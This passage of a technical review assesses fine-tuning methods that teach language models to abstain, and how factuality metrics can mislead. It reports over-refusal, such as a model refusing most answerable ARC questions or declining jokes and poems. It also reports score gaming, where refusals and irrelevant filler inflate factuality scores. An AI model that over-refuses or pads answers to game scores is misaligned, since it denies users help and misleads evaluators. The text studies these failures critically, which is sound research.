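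| Training | NQ | TriviaQA (new) | BioASQ, biomedical (new) | ARC-Challenge (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 71.6 / 1.3 / 27.1 | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 |
| Standard SFT | 40.0 / 0.0 / 60.0 | 70.2 / 0.0 / 29.8 | 53.4 / 0.0 / 46.6 | 77.6 / 0.0 / 22.4 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 | 55.4 / 35.9 / 8.7 | 27.9 / 65.6 / 6.5 | 10.3 / 87.8 / 1.9 |
| RLKF | 28.7 / 30.7 / 40.6 | 57.6 / 23.2 / 19.2 | 43.3 / 27.6 / 29.1 | 54.9 / 5.2 / 39.9 |
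| Binary reward | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 76.8 / 0.0 / 23.2 | 66.0 / 0.0 / 34.0 | 82.4 / 0.0 / 17.6 |
| TruthRL | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 61.4 / 32.3 / 6.3 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 71.9 / 18.1 / 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 67.9 / 23.5 / 8.6 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 | 80.0 / 9.1 / 10.9 |

On NQ, KARL cut wrong answers from 55.3% to 16.7% while slightly raising the share of right ones. No other method that taught abstention kept as many right answers. But the binary reward produced 56.3% right answers, so KARL still loses many right answers the model could have given, even allowing for lucky guesses.

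Whether KARL is better than TruthRL depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On NQ, KARL gives 7.8 points more right answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones, so TruthRL is better if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. On BioASQ this threshold is 3.4. For Qwen2.5 7B on NQ it is only about 0.75, because KARL got 24.2% wrong and TruthRL only 5.1%. But TruthRL achieved this by abstaining on 83% of the questions, which might be acceptable in a medical service but would be in few general assistants.

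KARL's results depend on the mixture of rewards in the first stage. With no binary reward in that stage, the model answered only 36.0% of the NQ questions correctly and abstained on half. When the first stage used only binary reward, the model stopped abstaining and did not resume in the second stage, because that stage can reward abstentions only if the model produces some.

KARL needs a reference answer for every question and was designed for short replies. Gao and colleagues say its three outcomes (right, wrong and abstained) are too coarse for long answers. The model abstained on 11.3% of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, up from 2.1% before KARL training.

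### New subjects and new kinds of question

Zhang and colleagues describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks, and some of their evidence supports this. After R-Tuning, LLaMA 7B refused at least 95% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions, such as one about the lifespan of an invented animal. After standard SFT, it refused between 18% and 35%. But a model that refuses almost everything would also score well on such a test, and the results on answerable questions are much less consistent.

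R-Tuning produced too few refusals in one of the comparisons above and too many in the other. After training on TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B answered every NQ question and got 74.9% of them wrong. After training on NQ, Llama 3.1 8B refused 87.8% of the ARC-Challenge questions, although it could answer 81.7% of them correctly before training. The cause is hard to identify because the two comparisons used different models, data and settings. The change from open questions to multiple choice may have contributed to the second failure, but models trained with TruthRL and KARL abstained on only 18.1% and 9.1% of the questions after the same change.

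A prompt can also work better than abstention training on questions unlike the training data. On NQ, a prompt permitting Llama 3 8B to say "I don't know" gave 31.1% right and 38.6% wrong answers, while GRAIT gave 21.9% and 38.8%. On MMLU, the benchmark GRAIT was trained on, GRAIT did better. A trainer should therefore try a prompt before abstention training, and test both on subjects and formats that the training data leaves out.

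### Whether later training makes careful SFT unnecessary

Most assistants go through preference training and reinforcement learning after SFT. If those stages teach a model to abstain anyway, matching the SFT data to its knowledge may have little benefit. Becker and colleagues studied this using OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. They compared these checkpoints with two models they trained from the same base model using only SFT on the Open Assistant data.

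| Model | Refusals, 500 biographies | Biographies, supported claims | Biographies, share | WildHalu, supported claims | WildHalu, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 6,939 | 77.9% |
| OLMo 3 after preference training | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 7,566 | 76.6% |
| OLMo 3 after reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 7,235 | 78.5% |
| Standard SFT, Open Assistant | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% | 7,830 | 77.9% |
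| Recall Rewrite, Open Assistant | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% | 6,730 | 82.7% |

The later training stages taught OLMo 3 to decline. Preference training raised its refusals from 9 to 200, yet the total number of supported claims also rose, so it must have declined mostly when asked about people it had little to say about.

However, the biographies it still wrote did not have many fewer false claims. According to the table, the SFT checkpoint and the checkpoint after preference training each made about 21 false claims per biography, and reinforcement learning reduced this to about 17. The Recall Rewrite model made about 11, even though it agreed to write about more people. Its biographies also had fewer true claims, about 10 each compared with 18 after reinforcement learning. On WildHalu, where refusals were rare, the later stages barely changed the share of supported claims, while Recall Rewrite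 raised it by nearly five percentage points over standard SFT.

This evidence suggests that the later training stages mainly changed when OLMo 3 answers, while careful SFT with Recall Rewrite also changed what it puts in an answer. The comparison is not controlled, because OLMo's developers used different and much larger training datasets. Becker and colleagues also did not test preference training and reinforcement learning after Recall Rewrite, so nobody knows whether its benefit would remain.

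Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a model taught to abstain may stop doing so if the rewards in later training ignore abstention. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 32.5% of the NQ questions before training with the binary reward, and on none afterward. A trainer who has taught a model to say "I don't know" should therefore check the rewards in every later stage and measure abstention again after the last stage.

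## Judging whether a method worked

A fine-tuned model can score better because it recalls more, guesses less, writes less or refuses more, and a single score rarely shows which. After one model was trained with KnowRL, a reinforcement learning method, its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of difficult trivia questions, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. That figure excludes refusals, which rose from 10% to 93% of the 500 questions tested. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports that correct answers fell from nine to two, so the 5.7% was two correct answers out of the 35 questions the model attempted.

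### What each score counts

For short questions, exact-match accuracy is the share of all questions where the model's reply is the same as the reference answer. It gives no credit for abstaining, so it is better to report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Accuracy also depends on how clear the questions are. Clarifying or removing PopQA's ambiguous questions raised standard SFT's accuracy by 9.5 points, about six times the gain from Liu and colleagues' method.

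For long answers, suppose the checking program finds $S_i$ supported and $U_i$ unsupported claims in answer $i$. There are three common scores:

- The number of supported claims is the sum of all the $S_i$. It measures coverage.
- The share of supported claims is that sum divided by the total number of supported and unsupported claims. Refusals contain no claims, so they don't affect it.
- FActScore takes the share within each answer and averages it over the prompts. Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported.

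With $r$ refusals among $n$ prompts, their version of FActScore is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(r + \sum_{i\ \text{answered}} \frac{S_i}{S_i + U_i}\right).$$

If answers without claims count as fully supported, a model that refuses every prompt scores 100%. Counting them as zero is just as misleading. Amatya and colleagues tested a model that had learned to answer in a word or two after training with FAITH, another reinforcement learning method. On general factual prompts, its average share of supported claims was 10% when answers without claims counted as zero, and 78% when the researchers left those answers out.

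Refusals have their own precision and recall. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses, and precision is the share of its refusals that fall on unanswerable questions. (Some papers also use "precision" for the share of supported claims.)

Coverage is hard to turn into a percentage because nobody knows how many facts a complete answer should contain. VeriScore, a widely used checking program, estimates it by dividing the number of supported claims by $K$, the median number of claims in the answers under comparison. Adding another model to the comparison can therefore change every model's score. Amatya and colleagues scored one model's biographies with different values of $K$, and its F1 score, which combines the share of supported claims with coverage, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) avoids the problem by reporting the raw number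 of supported claims. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds a list of relevant facts from retrieved documents and measures how many of them the answer covers.

The choice of denominator for completeness can reverse a result. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* measured completeness both against a full answer and against the number of correct statements the base model could produce. For Mistral 7B's biographies, HALT's F1 score was slightly below that of standard fine-tuning by the first measure (0.13 versus 0.14) and far above it by the second (0.68 versus 0.20). But the base model averaged only about 0.6 correct statements per biography, so a "complete" answer by the second measure could be nearly empty.

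### How refusals raised one score by 42 points

On 500 biographies, Recall Rewrite, which removes claims the base model can't recall from the training answers, raised FActScore from 34.1 to 76.4. Refusals rose from 4 to 252, and supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Becker and colleagues warn that the higher score reflects a more cautious model. They don't give the average without refusals, but it follows from their figures:

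$$\frac{500 \times 34.1 - 4 \times 100}{496} \approx 34 \qquad\qquad \frac{500 \times 76.4 - 252 \times 100}{248} \approx 52$$

The gain shrinks from 42 points to about 19. Some of the remaining gain probably comes from the Recall Rewrite model answering about easier people, since about 49% of the standard SFT model's claims about those people were already true.

If the standard model had refused 252 people chosen at random, its FActScore would also have risen, to about 67. If it had refused the same people as the Recall Rewrite model, its score would have been about 74, assuming it averaged 49% on the rest. Most of the 42-point gain would therefore have appeared without any change in what the model writes when it answers.

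The refusals were well chosen. For 224 of the 252 people the new model refused to describe, fewer than 40% of the standard model's claims were true. The standard model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. It was mostly correct about only one of the 252, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. On WildHalu, which covers a wider range of subjects, it was mostly correct about eight of the 55 subjects refused. One was the blood thinner Lovenox, about which it made 21 claims, all true. Any trainer can check refusals this way by reading what the standard model wrote for each prompt that the new model refuses.

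### Whether Prereq-Tune gains accuracy by writing less

Prereq-Tune's biographies contain fewer claims than those from standard SFT, so its higher accuracy might come at the cost of true information. Liu and colleagues report the accuracy and the number of claims but not the number of true ones. Multiplying the two gives an estimate:

| Training | Claims per biography | Accuracy | True claims | False claims |
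|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 20.8 | 32.7% | 6.8 | 14.0 |
| Familiar examples only | 15.4 | 41.2% | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| Prereq-Tune | 16.0 | 45.3% | 7.2 | 8.8 |

Prereq-Tune removes about five false claims per biography without losing true ones. Training on familiar people removes almost as many false claims but also loses about half a true claim per biography. These counts are approximate because they are calculated from accuracy averaged over people, and a model may write more about the people it knows best. The difference between 6.8 and 7.2 true claims is too small to rely on, but the fall in false claims is much larger.

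### Refusing the right questions

Becker and colleagues used UnknownBench to test whether a model recognises a question with no answer, which biographies of real people don't test. UnknownBench has three parts, each with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. In FalseQA, the unanswerable questions rest on a false premise. In NEC, they ask about invented concepts, and in RefuNQ, they are ordinary questions with a made-up word in place of a noun.

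| Test | Standard SFT, precision | Standard SFT, recall | Recall Rewrite, precision | Recall Rewrite, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 83.1% | 56.6% | 74.0% | 64.1% |
| NEC | 79.0% | 43.9% | 71.4% | 66.3% |
| RefuNQ | 67.7% | 50.7% | 62.6% | 79.1% |

On RefuNQ, wrong refusals nearly doubled even though recall rose by 28 points and precision fell by only 5. For every 100 answerable questions, the standard model refused about 24 and the Recall Rewrite model about 47.

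Precision also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If 100 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, the Recall Rewrite model would correctly refuse 79 of them and wrongly refuse about 426 of the other 900. Its precision would be 16%, compared with 19% for standard SFT. A trainer should therefore report the refusal rates on answerable and unanswerable questions separately, since neither rate depends on that share.

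UnknownBench counts a question as answerable if an answer exists, even if the model doesn't know it. Some of the 47 refusals may therefore be what the trainer wants from a model with 4 billion parameters. UnknownBench can't distinguish these from over-refusals, because that would require testing the base model on each answerable question.

The benchmark gives better evidence of what teaches a model to refuse. Becker and colleagues compared models whose training data contained the same number of refusals but different shares of known claims. The model trained only on known claims had the highest F1 score for refusals on all three parts of the benchmark. When half or none of the claims were known, recall on NEC and RefuNQ fell to about the level of the other methods, and precision was lower.

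### Errors by automatic fact-checkers

Amatya and colleagues tested VeriScore by labelling 300 claims by hand. Where the two human judges agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If those rates held for all claims and VeriScore accepted 35% of them, about 57% should have been accepted. The human judges agreed on only 78% of the claims, and both said that 24 of the 300 were not claims at all.

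Many wrong rejections happen because the checker can't find evidence for a true claim, so the choice of documents matters a great deal. The untrained model's biographies scored 35% with web search and 14% with only the subject's Wikipedia article. The change also moved two of the five trained models from below the untrained one to above it. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) shows this dependence by reporting separate scores for evidence from a single page, from added search results and from added linked pages. It also reports that long-form checking was especially difficult outside English.

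Programs also differ in how they treat claims that the evidence doesn't settle. Suppose the evidence supports five claims, contradicts two and doesn't settle three. VeriScore counts the last three as unsupported, so the share of supported claims is 50%. Becker and colleagues' checker leaves them out, which raises the share to 71%.

Vague claims cause the opposite error because they are easy to support. Becker and colleagues found that their checker could accept a sentence such as "she has released several albums" even when the biography described a person who doesn't exist. Methods that remove unfamiliar details may leave vaguer sentences behind, so this error probably favours those methods. A filter like the one Liu and colleagues used against vague praise would reduce the error.

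True but irrelevant claims can also inflate factuality scores. Amatya and colleagues trained a model with the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which depends mainly on how many claims the evidence supports. When they asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality. Such filler appeared in about two fifths of the long answers from every method except FAITH. Removing it lowered the average share of supported claims by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on general factual prompts. These are upper limits, because only 55% of the claims the filtering program removed were actually irrelevant.

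### Test sets about single named subjects

The prompts in Biography and WildHalu are requests to describe one person, place or thing. Becker and colleagues point out that neither test covers prompts whose facts concern several subjects, such as a comparison of two medicines. Both tests also leave out tasks that need few facts. Becker and colleagues' model refused to write jokes and poems, which they discovered only because they also ran an instruction-following test.

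Results also depend on how famous the test subjects are, since models know much less about obscure people. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* addresses this with test sets that let the researcher control how popular the subjects are. A trainer should report results for famous and obscure subjects separately, because an average may depend more on which people were chosen than on the method.

### Accuracy at equal coverage

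Long answers are less accurate than short ones. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) attributes this mainly to models running out of facts, not to early errors causing later ones. A model that stops sooner will therefore score better, even if it hasn't learned more or become better at judging what it knows.

A fair comparison holds coverage fixed. In Becker and colleagues' results, the main version of Recall Rewrite had a higher share of supported biography claims than UNITcut (56.2% versus 45.1%), but it produced only about half as many supported claims (2,561 versus 5,043). Another version of Recall Rewrite, with a looser test for known claims and fewer refusals, did worse than UNITcut on both measures, with 43.2% and 3,870. Finding out which method is better at the main version's coverage would require making UNITcut stricter until its coverage was just as low.

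### A test protocol

These results suggest the following procedure for comparing a new method with standard SFT:

1. Before fine-tuning, question the base model repeatedly and build one test set of facts it knows and another of facts it doesn't. Keep both out of the training data, along with their subjects. Add some questions about invented things, which no model can know.
2. On the known set, count right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and compare them with the base model's. Wrong answers indicate lost knowledge or poor recall, and refusals are over-refusals.
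3. On the unknown set, count how often the model gives a wrong answer when it could have abstained. This measures invention, which accuracy on known facts can't detect.
4. Use the training format for some questions and new wordings, subjects and formats for others. Damage and refusals may appear in only one of these groups.
5. For long answers, report true claims, false claims and refusals per prompt. Compare the models on the subjects that both answered, and check a sample of accepted and rejected claims by hand.
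6. Train several versions of each method, from cautious to talkative, and compare their accuracy at equal coverage.
7. Train a control on answers cut at random to the same length, as in the HALT experiments. If the method also adds refusals, give the control equally many, placed at random. The method has to beat this control to show that the choice of what to remove matters.
8. Run general tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following, and count refusals separately from mistakes.
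9. Repeat the training with different random seeds, and use statistical tests that compare the models question by question.

The last step matters because many published gains are small. With 500 questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points. A small net change can also result from many individual changes that mostly cancel out. In one of Amatya and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning corrected 38 TruthfulQA answers and made 42 correct ones wrong. The checker adds noise too. When they ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

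### Comparing results across papers

Percentages from different papers are usually not comparable, even when the test has the same name. Lin and colleagues, who introduced FLAME, reported that 44.7% of the claims in biographies were true after standard SFT on Llama 2 70B. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with the same base model and number of biographies, they got 53.9%. In another case, regenerating a test set changed a model's score by about 19 points, even though the model's weights were identical. These differences are larger than most of the gains reported for these methods.

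Similar drops in accuracy also don't always indicate equal forgetting. Accuracy fell by up to 14 points in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments and by about 15 in Kaplan and colleagues'. But about a third of Gekhman and colleagues' test questions were unknown to the base model, while Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts the base model knew well.

The direction of an effect is easier to compare across studies, provided each study has its own standard SFT model. UNITcut, which removes the least certain claims from the training answers, raised the share of true claims on Llama-3.1-8B in Wu and colleagues' experiments, and on Qwen 3 4B when Becker and colleagues reused the same biography and WildHalu tests. The evidence for FLAME's version of SFT is much weaker. FLAME's SFT gained 4.8 points in the original experiment but only 0.7 in the reconstruction, and it lost about 2 points in the studies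 by Becker and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues.

The reconstruction also contradicts the finding that FLAME's full training, including preference training, does not make the model less helpful. An automatic judge preferred the FLAME model's answers to the standard model's 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original study. Amatya and colleagues had to replace unreleased reward models and used a newer judge, so they can't say how much of the difference comes from the method.

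In their broader comparison, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five methods, including FLAME, KnowRL and FAITH, none of which improved it substantially. This doesn't rule out the original gains, because they ran each method only once, with small adapters and often much shorter training. They also took FLAME's training answers from Llama 2 70B, although FLAME is meant to match the answers to the model's own knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been fine-tuned and refused 81% of the SimpleQA questions, so it had less guessing left to remove than a model fresh from pre-training.
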